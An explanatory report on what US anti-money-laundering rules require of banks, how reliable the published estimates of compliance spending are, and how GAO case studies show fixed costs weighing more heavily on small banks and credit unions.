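# What anti-money-laundering compliance costs and how the burden falls on smaller institutions

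## What do anti-money-laundering rules require of a bank?

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income, usually by moving them through banks and other financial firms. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require these firms to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspected criminal money to the government. The firms bear the cost of producing the reports. Most of the good evidence on that cost, and on why it weighs more on small banks than on large ones, comes from the United States, which has the best cost data by bank size. This section therefore begins with American law.

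American AML duties rest on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which requires financial firms to keep records and report certain transactions. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, writes the detailed rules and collects the reports. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) describes how the duties grew. A 1992 statute let the Treasury set minimum standards for a firm's internal AML controls. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required firms to have programmes that meet such standards and to identify their customers. FinCEN later wrote a rule, which banks have had to apply since May 2018, requiring them to find out who owns or controls a company. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 then ordered the Treasury to publish national priorities for AML work, in the hope that banks would focus on what helps law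 enforcement most. These rules also cover casinos, insurers, securities brokers, dealers in precious metals and other businesses.

Other countries have similar laws, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose members write its recommendations into their own law. *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a guide from the software vendor Sanction Scanner, summarizes Recommendation 20 as requiring financial firms to report promptly when they suspect that funds come from crime or are linked to terrorist financing. Firms send these reports to a national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is FinCEN. A bank in Germany or Singapore therefore takes its customers through much the same steps as an American bank, though the forms and thresholds differ.

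### One business customer, from application to report

Suppose a small limited liability company that sells restaurant equipment wholesale wants to open an account. Three people own 50, 30 and 20 percent of it, and a hired manager runs it.

The bank begins with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is before and during the business relationship. It takes the company's name, address and taxpayer number and compares them with documents or with outside databases. (From a private individual it would also need a date of birth.)

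The bank must next identify the people behind the company, whom the law calls beneficial owners. FFIEC's *Beneficial Ownership Requirements for Legal Entity Customers*, part of the manual that American bank examiners share, sets out two tests. Under the control test, the bank must identify one person with significant responsibility for running the company, here the hired manager. Under the ownership test, it must identify everyone who owns 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly. The holders of 50 and 30 percent meet that test, but the holder of 20 percent does not. Because at most four people can each own 25 percent, a company has between one and five beneficial owners under these tests.

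For each beneficial owner, the bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify enough to form a reasonable belief that it knows who the person is. It may generally take the customer's word that these people are the owners, unless it knows of something that casts doubt on the claim. If a customer lists someone as owning 30 percent, for example, the bank must verify that person's identity but does not normally have to prove the size of the stake. Its written procedures must also cover when to refuse an account, when to limit its use while the bank tries to verify an identity, and when to close it if verification fails.

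Until February 2026, the bank had to check the company's ownership information every time the company opened another account, even if only to confirm that nothing had changed. An order that the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small firms, dates to 13 February ended that requirement. FinCEN says the order requires the bank to identify and verify the owners when the company opens its first account, when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, and when the bank's own risk procedures call for it. In November, FinCEN proposed making this relief a permanent part of the rule. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the same proposal would stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for a beneficial owner. It would also confirm that banks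 may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors warrant it. FinCEN is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

Companies once had to report their owners directly to FinCEN, separately from the bank's own check. FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from this duty in August 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026), but banks must still check who owns them.

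Once the bank has confirmed the identities, it asks what the account is for, including how much cash the wholesaler expects to pay in and whether it buys from abroad. The bank uses the answers to build a customer risk profile, which determines how closely it will look at the account and gives it a baseline of normal activity. A wholesaler with local customers would usually rate as low risk. A business that cashes cheques or sends money abroad may need more work, and the law requires additional checks on certain accounts for foreign banks and on private accounts of senior foreign political figures. The bank's KYC duties are together called customer due diligence, which covers identifying the customer and its owners, rating the risk, and monitoring the account afterwards.

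How a bank monitors for suspicious activity depends a good deal on its size. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* describes two methods. In the manual method, employees review regular printouts of transactions such as large cash deposits and wire transfers. In the automated method, software tests every account against a set of rules or the customer's own history. Large banks, and banks with many branches or many higher-risk customers, typically use the automated method. Counter staff may also notice activity that neither method would catch.

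Suppose the wholesaler, which had told the bank to expect cheques and transfers, deposits $9,000 in cash on each of four days within a fortnight. Each deposit falls just short of the routine cash report's threshold, which is anything above $10,000, but together they total $36,000. Splitting cash to avoid a report is itself an offence, known as structuring. The bank's filter would miss this pattern if it checked only for single days above $10,000, but would produce an alert if it added up smaller deposits over two weeks.

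An alert prompts an employee to review the customer's file and earlier transactions, search outside sources and perhaps call the customer. If there is an innocent explanation, such as a clearance sale of used ovens to buyers who paid in cash, the bank closes the alert. Establishing that a crime took place is the job of law enforcement, not the employee.

If the bank finds no good explanation, the findings go to the officer or committee that decides whether to file a report. The bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to FinCEN, when a transaction or group of transactions totals at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the BSA, or that the transaction makes no sense for this customer and has no reasonable explanation. The bank must also report suspected abuse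 by its own insiders, whatever the amount. FFIEC calls the decision whether to file "an inherently subjective judgment" and instructs examiners to check that the bank has a sound process for making it, rather than second-guess each result.

The bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The clock starts when a review gives the bank reason to regard the activity as suspicious, not when the software raises the alert. The examiners' manual has long advised banks to document decisions not to file, and a cautious bank will write up each one. Guidance issued in October 2025 clarified that neither the BSA nor its regulations require such a record, as JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports* explains. The same guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with other agencies, states that a bank need not carry out a separate review of a customer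 after filing to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. Many banks had come to treat such reviews as compulsory.

The bank must not reveal the report to the wholesaler, but it may still ask about the source of the cash. Regulators reassured banks of this in a joint statement in September 2026, explaining that the secrecy covers the SAR and anything that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. Federal law protects the bank from civil suits over what it reports. The bank may choose to close the account after filing, but it does not have to.

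American financial firms filed more than 2.3 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in 2019, and banks filed about half of them, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO also surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations between 2015 and 2018 had used Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) reports, which include SARs, in that work. The survey did not put a value on this use, so it doesn't show whether the reports are worth their cost.

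### Duties that do not depend on suspicion

A currency transaction report (CTR) requires no judgement about the customer. The bank files one with FinCEN for any cash transaction above $10,000, and it must combine transactions made on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. If the wholesaler had paid in its $36,000 in one deposit, the bank would have filed a CTR whether or not anyone found the deposit odd. Banks can exempt some customers, including government bodies, listed companies and certain ordinary businesses, but they generally have to file a form first and review the exemption every year.

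Roughly every two weeks, FinCEN also sends banks the names of people and firms under investigation, and each bank has 14 days to search its records and report any match. Banks must record details of every funds transfer of $3,000 or more. They must keep identification records for five years after an account closes, and copies of SARs and CTRs for five years after filing.

Behind all this stands the compliance programme, a written set of arrangements that the bank's board must approve. It has at least four parts:

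- internal controls, meaning the procedures by which the bank meets each duty;
- a responsible person, often known as the BSA officer, who runs compliance from day to day;
- training for the staff whose work touches on the rules;
- independent testing, by an outside firm or by bank employees.

A bank with two branches needs every one of these, and so does a bank with two thousand. The law leaves room for a simpler programme where the risks are simpler, and FFIEC observes that a small bank may have the same few employees read the reports, research the alerts and write the SARs, where a large bank gives each task a department. What the small bank cannot do is leave a part out. (FinCEN proposed in April 2026 to change the programme rules so that firms can move effort from low risks to high ones.)

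Four federal agencies examine banks for compliance, depending on the bank's charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines national banks, the Federal Reserve examines state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines other insured state banks. The National Credit Union Administration examines credit unions, which are cooperatives owned by their depositors. FinCEN can also impose civil penalties. Violations are common but mostly minor. GAO reports that the agencies cited about 23 percent of the banks they supervised each year in fiscal years 2015 to 2018. Only a small share of the violations concerned weaknesses in the compliance programme itself, which can legally require an agency to take formal action.

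### Terms for cost and size

Direct costs are what a bank spends on compliance work. To measure them at a sample of banks, GAO collected data on staff time and salaries, outside vendors such as independent auditors, and specialised software. Indirect costs, which produce no invoice, include losing customers who give up halfway through a long application and staying out of profitable but awkward lines of business. Studies that count only direct costs will understate the total by an amount that is hard to check.

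A fixed cost stays the same however many customers or transactions a bank has. The costs of the BSA officer and the independent test are close to fixed, since even a bank with very little activity needs both. A variable cost, such as the hours spent investigating alerts, grows with the number of customers, alerts or reports. If a bank has fixed costs F, variable costs v for each customer, and n customers, then compliance costs it F/n + v per customer. If the number of customers grows tenfold, F/n falls to a tenth while v stays the same. *The Weight of Compliance*, by Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, points to this kind of overhead, which does not depend on the bank's scale, as a reason why small banks pay more in proportion. Real costs seldom fit neatly into either category. One analyst may handle a growing number of alerts for years before the bank has to hire a second, and a software licence that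 is fixed this year may cost more at renewal if the bank has added accounts.

To compare banks of different sizes, researchers divide compliance cost by a measure of the whole business, such as total assets or noninterest expense. Noninterest expense is a bank's operating costs, such as pay, premises and software, without the interest it pays. Excluding interest makes sense because interest moves with market rates and has nothing to do with compliance. The same bank can look quite different under the two measures, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

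A "community bank" is a small bank with a local, ordinary deposit and loan business, but the exact definition varies. The FDIC's definition is based on a bank's activities and geographic reach as well as its assets, while other studies use only a size cutoff. GAO combined the two approaches, defining "small community banks" as those that met the FDIC definition and had assets of $250 million or less. Community banks in other studies may be many times larger.

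Governments have also begun to ask for customer checks from cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. These companies, like banks, vary greatly in size. A hyperscaler is one of the few very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A neocloud is a newer and usually smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips. Tiering, which means setting lighter or heavier duties by size, activity or risk, is a question for cloud providers as well as banks.

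## How much is spent on anti-money-laundering compliance worldwide?

Financial firms do not publish what they spend on AML compliance. In a bank's accounts, the cost of the BSA officer or the monitoring software is included in noninterest expense without being listed separately. Totals for a country or for the world therefore come from surveys. Most of the public figures come from one series, the "True Cost" reports of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a RELX subsidiary that sells identity checks, screening data and other compliance tools to banks.

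The latest estimate of worldwide compliance spending is $206.1 billion (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2023). The company's earlier world totals were $180.9 billion in *Financial Services Firms Spend $180.9 Billion on Financial Crime Compliance* (2020), $213.9 billion in *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Study* (2021) and $274.1 billion in the 2022 edition of that study. For the United States alone, LexisNexis Risk Solutions (2018) estimated $25.3 billion a year, based on a survey of just over 150 managers at banks, investment firms, asset managers and insurers.

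The table shows these totals alongside two of the regional figures. Future Nexus' *Financial crime compliance a $57B task* (2022) and FutureCFO (2022) reported the 2022 regional figures, which come from separate regional editions.

| Edition | People surveyed | World total | US and Canada | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 898 | $180.9bn | $31.5bn | $6.1bn |
| 2021 | 1,015 | $213.9bn | $42.0bn | $12.1bn |
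| 2022 | 1,088 | $274.1bn | $56.7bn | $50.1bn |
| 2023 | 1,181 | $206.1bn | $61bn | about $45bn |

The years are those of publication. The $213.9 billion in the 2021 edition, for instance, is an estimate of costs in 2020.

### From a thousand answers to a world total

The 2021 edition explains the calculation in a footnote. Each respondent estimates their firm's annual spending. The researchers average these estimates by firm type and size, for example across banks with less than $1 billion in assets. They multiply each average by the projected number of such firms in the country, adjust for firms that run more than one compliance operation, and add up the results.

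The method is weak because each average rests on so few answers. Excluding Britain, which had its own survey, the 2021 edition covered 25 countries, with about 40 respondents per country. Dividing them among four types of firm and at least three size bands leaves three or four answers per average. Multiplying each average by the number of firms then magnifies any error. LexisNexis counts more than 6,000 financial institutions in the United States, so an average that is $1 million too high adds more than $6 billion to the American total.

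Some of the results look odd. The 2021 edition puts spending at $57.1 billion in Germany and $35.2 billion in the United States, although the United States has more financial institutions than any other country in the study. The larger German firms reported spending about two and a half times as much on average as larger American firms. That difference may be real, but a few unusual respondents could also produce it. The published total also seems to contain an addition error, because the regional figures add up to $217.3 billion, which is $3.4 billion more than the total. The amount given for the Middle East is also $3.4 billion.

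These totals include more than AML spending. Respondents oversee sanctions monitoring as well as KYC checks, transaction monitoring and AML work, and LexisNexis calls all of this "financial crime compliance". Sanctions rules forbid dealings with listed people, firms and governments, and a bank would have to screen for them even without the BSA. The totals also omit some AML spending, because they cover only the countries surveyed and leave out casinos, dealers in precious metals and other businesses with AML duties.

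LexisNexis also sells compliance tools, and a large and rising total helps it market them. A short promotional version of the 2020 edition of LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance Study* reports that firms with more layers of compliance technology spend less per compliance employee, and it ends by offering the company's own tools. The figures may still be accurate, and the company discloses more of its method than many vendors would, but nobody without a stake in the answer has produced a world total to compare them with.

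### Why the years do not compare

The world total fell by a quarter, or $68 billion, between the 2022 and 2023 editions. Yet nearly all the institutions surveyed in 2023 said their costs had risen over the previous twelve months. In the United States and Canada, 98 percent said so, according to Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023* (2023), the North American part of a survey that LexisNexis commissioned. Unless a great many firms closed, costs cannot have risen at almost every firm and fallen by a quarter overall, so the two totals must cover different things.

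Almost the whole fall between the two editions must have come from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. North America rose by about $4 billion and Asia-Pacific fell by about $5 billion, so those changes nearly cancel out, and Latin America had accounted for only $5.9 billion in the 2021 edition. The 2021 figure for Europe, the Middle East and Africa was $157.3 billion, and Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, reported the 2023 figure as $85 billion, although European banks did not halve their compliance departments in those years.

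Forrester describes a simpler calculation than the one in the 2021 edition. It says it multiplied the average reported cost in each region by the number of financial institutions there, and it does not mention size bands. Without size bands, the estimate can depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. Suppose a country has 10 large firms that spend $20 million each and 990 small ones that spend $1 million each, for a true total of $1.19 billion. If a survey reaches six large firms and four small ones, their average is $12.4 million. Multiplying that by 1,000 firms gives $12.4 billion, about ten times the true total. If the survey reached only small firms, the estimate would be $1 billion, which is slightly too low.

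The 2023 sample leaned heavily towards large firms. Of the 160 respondents in the United States and Canada, 62 percent worked at institutions with assets of $10 billion or more. About 2.5 percent of insured American banks were that large in 2018. Forrester may have weighted the answers to correct for this, but it does not say so in its description of the method. The effect could differ by region, depending on who answered.

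The choice of countries also affects the total. In its 2021 edition, LexisNexis covered India, Indonesia, Singapore and the Philippines in Asia-Pacific. A year later it covered Australia, China, India, Japan and Malaysia, and the regional total quadrupled. China and Japan accounted for 79 percent of the new figure, or nearly $40 billion. If that figure went into the world total, adding the two countries explains about two-thirds of the rise from $213.9 billion to $274.1 billion, even though firms there were already spending money on compliance before LexisNexis counted it.

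The series is therefore a poor guide to growth. Respondents' reports that their own costs have risen are better evidence of whether total costs are rising, since each compares one firm with itself, but they don't show by how much.

### The British estimates

LexisNexis Risk Solutions produces its UK estimates with the consultancy Oxford Economics. The first, in Oxford Economics' *Cutting the costs of AML compliance* (2021), was £28.7 billion a year, based on a survey of 301 compliance leaders. LexisNexis later reported £34.2 billion for 2022 in *UK Financial Services Sector Spending £22k Per Hour Fighting Fraud* (2023) and £38.3 billion for 2023, based on 254 respondents, in *True Cost of Financial Crime Compliance 2024* (2024).

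The 2024 report sets out its calculation in enough detail to repeat it. It divides British financial firms into two groups by revenue and gives every firm in a group the same cost:

- 750 firms with revenue from £5 million to just under £50 million, at £6.8 million each, make £5.1 billion;
- 255 firms with revenue of £50 million or more, at £130 million each, make £33.2 billion.

The second group therefore accounts for almost nine-tenths of the national total, so the total depends mostly on the £130 million figure. Oxford Economics calculated this figure by multiplying the median ratio of compliance cost to assets under management (the money a firm looks after for clients), 0.43 percent, by median assets of £30 billion. A median is less sensitive than an average to one extreme answer, but a sector's total depends on what its largest firms spend, and multiplying a median by the number of firms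 does not capture that spending.

Other parts of the calculation are hard to believe. Of the 750 firms in the lower group, 330 have revenue below £10 million. On these figures, they would spend at least two-thirds of their revenue on compliance, and some would spend more than their entire revenue. To match survey answers about assets with official statistics about revenue, the report also assumes that revenue averages 25 percent of assets under management. At that rate, the typical large firm would take in £7.5 billion a year, and 255 such firms would take in £1.9 trillion.

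The publicity for these reports is also confusing. According to the 2024 report, British financial firms spend an average of £188 million each. For the 1,005 firms it counts, that would come to £189 billion, about five times the published total. The £188 million is probably the average for the respondents' firms, which are unusually large. It is far too high to use as the cost to a typical firm.

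The British total is also hard to reconcile with the world total for the same year. France and Germany made up over two-thirds of the $85 billion for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which leaves less than $29 billion for all the other countries in the region combined. The British estimate alone is larger than that, at £38.3 billion. Either the regional figure leaves Britain out, or the two methods produce very different estimates for Britain.

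The British report's breakdown of firms' spending is more useful than its national total, because the shares do not depend on scaling up to the whole country. About 66 percent goes on customer due diligence, broadly defined to include transaction monitoring and handling alerts. Fraud checks on new customers account for 11.5 percent. Much of this checking protects the bank's own money, and a bank would presumably pay for some of it without any AML law.

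### A check from below

Another way to test the totals is to start from what individual banks spend. GAO studied 11 American banks of different sizes and put their direct BSA costs for 2018 at anywhere between $14,000 and $21 million, or roughly 0.6 to 2 percent of noninterest expense. FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2018* puts the noninterest expense of all 5,406 insured banks and savings institutions that year at $459.3 billion. Applying the two ends of GAO's range to the whole industry gives:

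- 0.006 × $459.3 billion = $2.8 billion
- 0.02 × $459.3 billion = $9.2 billion

If the sample is representative, actual spending was probably closer to the lower end, because GAO found that the larger banks spent a smaller share, and 54 banks held more than half of the industry's assets. LexisNexis's figure for the same year, $25.3 billion, is about three to nine times as high. Insured banks would have had to spend 5.5 percent of their noninterest expense on AML work to account for all of it, well above GAO's range.

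Much of the gap arises because LexisNexis counted other kinds of firm as well as banks. It attributed $13 billion of its total to firms with more than $10 billion in assets and said they spent $18.9 million each on average, which implies about 690 firms. The FDIC counted only 137 insured banks of that size. At $18.9 million each, those banks would have spent $2.6 billion, and large insurers, asset managers and investment firms would have spent the other $10 billion or so.

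The two sources also count different costs. GAO included only the direct costs of BSA duties, while managers answering the LexisNexis survey could include sanctions screening or systems that serve several purposes.

The very largest banks could account for more of the gap. The biggest spender in GAO's sample spent $21 million, while nine American banks had assets above $250 billion in 2018. A bank that clears payments for foreign banks in dozens of countries has far more to monitor than a domestic lender, so compliance may well take up a larger share of its expenses than it did at the larger banks in the sample. GAO sampled only 11 banks and did not choose them to represent the industry statistically, so the range of 0.6 to 2 percent has no calculated margin of error. Sampling a few different banks could have changed either end of the range.

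Even so, the check suggests that American banks spent single-digit billions of dollars directly on BSA duties in 2018. LexisNexis's $25.3 billion could still be about right for the whole financial sector and a broader set of duties, but it is a poor estimate of what banks alone spent to comply with the BSA.

### FinCEN's attempt to measure the cost

In September 2025, FinCEN proposed its own cost survey. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes a voluntary questionnaire for firms other than banks: casinos, insurers, dealers in precious metals, lenders, credit card operators and money services businesses, which include companies that transmit money or cash cheques. FinCEN wanted to know their direct compliance costs, counting only the AML share of any expense that also served another purpose, such as fraud monitoring. Data on that share would help with one of the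 main weaknesses of the LexisNexis totals.

In the notice, FinCEN also estimated the time firms would spend answering the questionnaire, not complying with AML rules. It expected 279,715 firms to spend eight hours each, or about 2.2 million hours altogether. FinCEN called the eight hours a high estimate, chosen because other agencies might use the same questionnaire with more complex firms. Of the expected respondents, 229,161 were agents of money services businesses, such as a shop that handles transfers for a larger company.

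The Treasury has since reduced the plan to a pilot. According to Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026), a notice of 28 April 2026 limits the first round to money services businesses, which FinCEN will reach through their trade associations. Comments were due by 28 May. FinCEN will consider extending the survey to other non-bank firms, depending on the results.

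Even a successful pilot would not measure the cost to banks, and its cost estimates could be too high. The Treasury has said it may use the answers to support deregulation, which gives firms that want lighter rules a reason to volunteer and to overestimate their costs. FinCEN has promised not to use responses for supervision or enforcement, which should at least make firms less afraid to answer frankly.

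### What the spending buys

Ronald Pol's 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice* is the best-known attempt to compare the cost of compliance with its results. Pol concluded that compliance costs more than a hundred times the amount of criminal money that authorities recover, and estimated its effect on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent. The exact ratio deserves little trust because the worldwide cost totals are unreliable. But even if Pol's cost figure were five times too high, compliance would still cost more than twenty times what the authorities recover.

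The criminologists Peter Reuter and Mirko Nazzari reached a similarly bleak view in *Crime and Justice*. According to Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*, they found that banks' controls had become more sophisticated, costly and intrusive, but found no evidence that money laundering had declined since the international system began in 1989. Reuter called the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched". They estimate that less than 5 percent of criminal money is eventually recovered, a looser bound than Pol's. They also count the harm to innocent customers whose accounts banks freeze or close, which no compliance budget includes.

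The lack of evidence that laundering has declined does not establish that it hasn't, because launderers do not report their turnover and nobody knows how much they would have moved without the controls. Oxford Economics' *The True Cost of Compliance* (2024) compares its figure of £38.3 billion for British compliance spending with a National Crime Agency estimate that at least £36 billion is laundered in the country each year. The £36 billion is a minimum, and it is what is still laundered with the controls in place, so spending more than that on compliance is not necessarily absurd.

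Defenders of the system reply that recovered money is the wrong measure because it misses two benefits. The checks may deter traffickers from using banks, and the reports can help convict people who have already spent the proceeds. Deterrence is plausible but unmeasured. There is decent evidence for the second benefit. Besides the finding that most federal investigators use BSA reports, GAO (2020) estimated that at least 74 percent of the law enforcement staff who used them had either no other source for the same information or only a less efficient one. Without the reports, an investigator may have to use informants or surveillance to find out where a suspect banks, then subpoena each bank's records, which can take weeks or months. A suspicious activity report identifies the bank, which must hand over its supporting documents on request, without a subpoena.

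About 78 percent of those who used the reports in investigations also found them helpful at least occasionally for identifying assets to seize or return to victims, and 61 percent for narrowing an investigation or ruling it out. Agencies with direct access searched FinCEN's database in about 133,000 cases in 2018, up from 102,000 in 2014, but fewer than 1 percent of local law enforcement agencies had direct access.

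None of this shows how many convictions or seizures depended on the banks' reports. ABA Banking Journal, a bankers' trade publication, quotes a later GAO report which found that law enforcement agencies largely do not collect data on how the banks' reports affect case outcomes. FinCEN therefore cannot tell banks which of their reports proved useful, so a bank that wants to spend less on useless reports has little information about which ones those are.

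The defence also applies to only part of the spending. In the British breakdown, suspicious activity reporting accounts for 6.6 percent of compliance spending and internal investigations for another 6.4 percent. Far more goes on identifying, screening and monitoring customers, the great majority of whom will never appear in a report. Some of that work makes the reports possible, since a report that names the wrong person is of little use to an investigator. The rest can be justified only by deterrence, a benefit nobody has managed to measure.

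## What does compliance cost a single bank, and which parts are fixed?

The most detailed figures for single banks come from the study GAO published in September 2020. GAO staff visited 11 banks and credit unions between August and November 2019 and added up each one's 2018 costs task by task, asking who did the work, what they earned and how long it took. For currency transaction reports (CTRs), for example, they multiplied the number of reports by the time each one took and the pay of the employees who completed it. They then added the cost of software and outside vendors, counting only the share of each contract that served BSA compliance.

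GAO drew its sample from ordinary retail banks and credit unions. It sorted them into ten groups by type, size and how often they filed suspicious activity reports (SARs), and chose institutions with assets near the median for their group. It left out recently merged banks and specialists such as internet-only and credit card banks, and checked that none of the 11 institutions it chose had faced a formal BSA enforcement action in recent years. The figures therefore exclude fines and the cost of fixing a programme that regulators have found deficient. The federal government assessed about $5.2 billion in fines for BSA violations between January 2009 and December 2015.

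GAO covered too few institutions to represent the industry. It also left out office space and depreciation on computers, and many of its time estimates rest on the judgement of the banks' own staff. But GAO did count the hours that tellers and branch managers spent on compliance. It therefore put one bank's cost at about $15 million, compared with the compliance department's 2018 budget of about $13 million, which included office space and travel.

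| Institution | Assets | Total cost, 2018 | Share of noninterest expense | Due diligence per new account | Cost per CTR | Cost per SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large bank A | over $100bn | $21m | 0.5% | $44 | $4 | $1,325 |
| Very large bank B | $51–100bn | $15m | 0.7% | $6 | $8 | $499 |
| Large bank | $1.1–5bn | $434,381 | 0.7% | $10 | $11 | $792 |
| Large community bank A | $501–600m | $168,201 | 1.1% | $17 | $10 | $4,088 |
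| Large community bank B | $401–500m | $92,021 | 0.4% | $5 | $10 | $309 |
| Large credit union A | $101–200m | $237,134 | 4.9% | $31 | $3 | $1,169 |
| Large credit union B | $101–200m | $72,836 | 1.1% | $6 | $7 | $5,882 |
| Small community bank A | $101–200m | $42,856 | 1.3% | $12 | $12 | $799 |
| Small community bank B | $101–200m | $81,447 | 2.4% | $18 | $5 | $17,773 |
| Small credit union A | up to $50m | $16,163 | 1.8% | $7 | $5 | $1,990 |
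| Small credit union B | up to $50m | $14,339 | 2.0% | $8 | $5 | $887 |

A "large" credit union is one with more than $50 million in assets, so the two large credit unions are in the same size bracket as the two small community banks.

Total compliance cost mostly rises with an institution's size, while its share of noninterest expense tends to fall. That share averaged 0.6 percent at the three largest institutions and 2 percent at the three smallest. Individual institutions ranged from 0.4 to 4.9 percent. The highest figure came from a credit union that served money services businesses and filed 17,691 currency transaction reports, so its size was not the main reason for its costs. The 11 case studies show the separate items that make up the total, but larger surveys are a better guide to how the burden changes with size.

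### Identifying customers

On average, customer due diligence accounted for 29 percent of an institution's compliance cost and reporting for 28 percent. The compliance programme (controls, testing and training) accounted for 18 percent, software and general outside vendors for 17 percent, and smaller duties such as recording funds transfers for the remaining 9 percent or so. These averages weight every institution equally, so a credit union that trained seven employees counts as much as a bank that trained 11,506. The two very large banks accounted for about 97 percent of the sample's total compliance spending, and they spent half of their money on due diligence.

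Staff at these banks needed about 30 minutes to collect and review the information for a personal account. A business account took more than an hour because staff often had to identify the owners and get documents from state agencies, such as proof of the company's registration. The cost per new account averaged $15 and did not fall with size. The largest bank spent $44 and the second largest $6, while the two smallest credit unions spent $7 and $8. Some of the difference comes from the kind of customer. In 2018 the largest bank opened more than 36,000 accounts for companies and other legal entities, and small credit union B opened one. These costs cover only account opening. GAO excluded later monitoring and the extra checks on higher-risk customers where it could, since those also apply to existing accounts.

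The rule on company owners that took effect in May 2018 also brought a one-time cost, which was not the same for every institution. Small credit union B spent less than $100 on updating its policies and training its staff. The largest bank spent about $3.7 million. It assigned two senior employees to the project for two years, changed its computer systems and trained about 4,000 people. The bank's spending comes to roughly $100 for each legal entity account it opened in 2018. The credit union opened only one such account, so its cost per account was less than $100.

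### Reports on cash and on suspicion

The 11 institutions spent $3 to $12 on each CTR, with an average of $7, and took about 19 minutes to research, complete and file it. CTRs and the paperwork for exempting customers from them made up only 3 percent of compliance costs on average.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) explains why a routine form can take 19 minutes. The bank must notice that a report is due, which may mean adding up cash that one person has handled at several branches and machines. It must also verify the identity of the person at the counter and collect details of anyone that person is acting for. The form has 57 fields. Banks differ on when they start collecting the details. One large bank records them for any cash transaction of $500 or more, in case further transactions that day take the total past $10,000, while three other large banks do not collect them below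 $10,000. Large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom used the exemptions, because exemptions take more time, cost more and carry more risk of a violation than filing the report.

FinCEN estimates that each CTR takes about 8 minutes. The American Bankers Association (2024) objected that this estimate rests on mistaken assumptions and substantially understates the work. The association has an interest in a higher number because it represents banks that would like to file fewer reports, but the GAO average is more than twice FinCEN's estimate.

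SARs cost far more, and the cost per report ranged from $309 to $17,773. At large community bank B, which had the lowest cost, most of the reports concerned customers who had split up cash deposits to avoid a CTR. This pattern is easy to recognise and describe, and employees spent less than two hours investigating and reporting each case. Small community bank B, which had the highest cost, filed only two reports all year. Both concerned possible fraud involving older customers, and each took about 80 hours.

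Those 160 hours can account for only part of the $35,547 that the bank spent on suspicious activity reporting, since even at $100 an hour they would cost $16,000. The bank had no specialised software, so most of the rest probably paid for the time employees spent watching for suspicious transactions. The bank would have had that expense even if it had filed no reports. If the same work had uncovered four cases instead of two, the cost per report would have been much lower.

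Monitoring and investigation accounted for about 83 percent of the cost of suspicious activity reporting at the eight institutions that could break the cost down by stage. Completing and filing the reports accounted for about 7 percent, and the rest went to managing the software and to outside auditors. At large community bank A, for example, employees reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports. The bank spent $36,789 on this work, or about $5 per alert and $4,088 per report. Because the cost depends mainly on the number of alerts, filing fewer reports saves a bank little unless it also has fewer alerts to review.

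The official cost estimate is much lower. In a February 2024 notice, FinCEN estimated that a SAR takes 1.98 hours of labour at $37.79 an hour, or about $75 per report. It multiplied this by the 4.37 million SARs filed in 2022 to get a national cost of $327 million. Even the cheapest SAR in the GAO sample cost four times FinCEN's $75. The two figures probably measure different things. Nine of the 11 institutions needed two hours or more just to research, complete and file a SAR, so FinCEN's estimate can include little of the monitoring that comes before. FinCEN had received 22 comments on an earlier version and said that none offered data to contradict the 1.98 hours.

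### The standing programme and its tools

GAO estimated costs for three of the compliance programme's four parts but gave no separate cost for the fourth, the BSA officer. It counted the officer's hours under the duties they were spent on and, where possible, excluded general reading to keep up with the field. The programme's 18 percent share of compliance costs therefore excludes most of what a bank pays for the officer, the cost people most readily think of as fixed.

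Internal controls cost most institutions little. The nine smaller ones spent an average of about $1,800 a year updating their written procedures and assessing their risks, and employees did the work part-time. The two very large banks needed full-time staff for it and spent about $500,000 and $200,000.

Independent testing is harder to do cheaply. All nine smaller institutions hired an outside auditor, at an average cost of about $14,000, with costs ranging from about $1,600 at each of the two smallest credit unions to nearly $42,000 at large credit union A. The two very large banks used their own audit teams and spent about $400,000 and $600,000. The small institutions paid far more in proportion to their expenses. Testing took about 0.18 percent of noninterest expense at small credit union A and about 0.01 percent at the largest bank.

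Training cost between $19 and $350 per employee. The law sets no length or frequency for training, so a bank has some freedom to spend less on it. Small credit union B showed its staff a recording of about an hour, while large credit union A paid a consultant to give each employee at least three hours.

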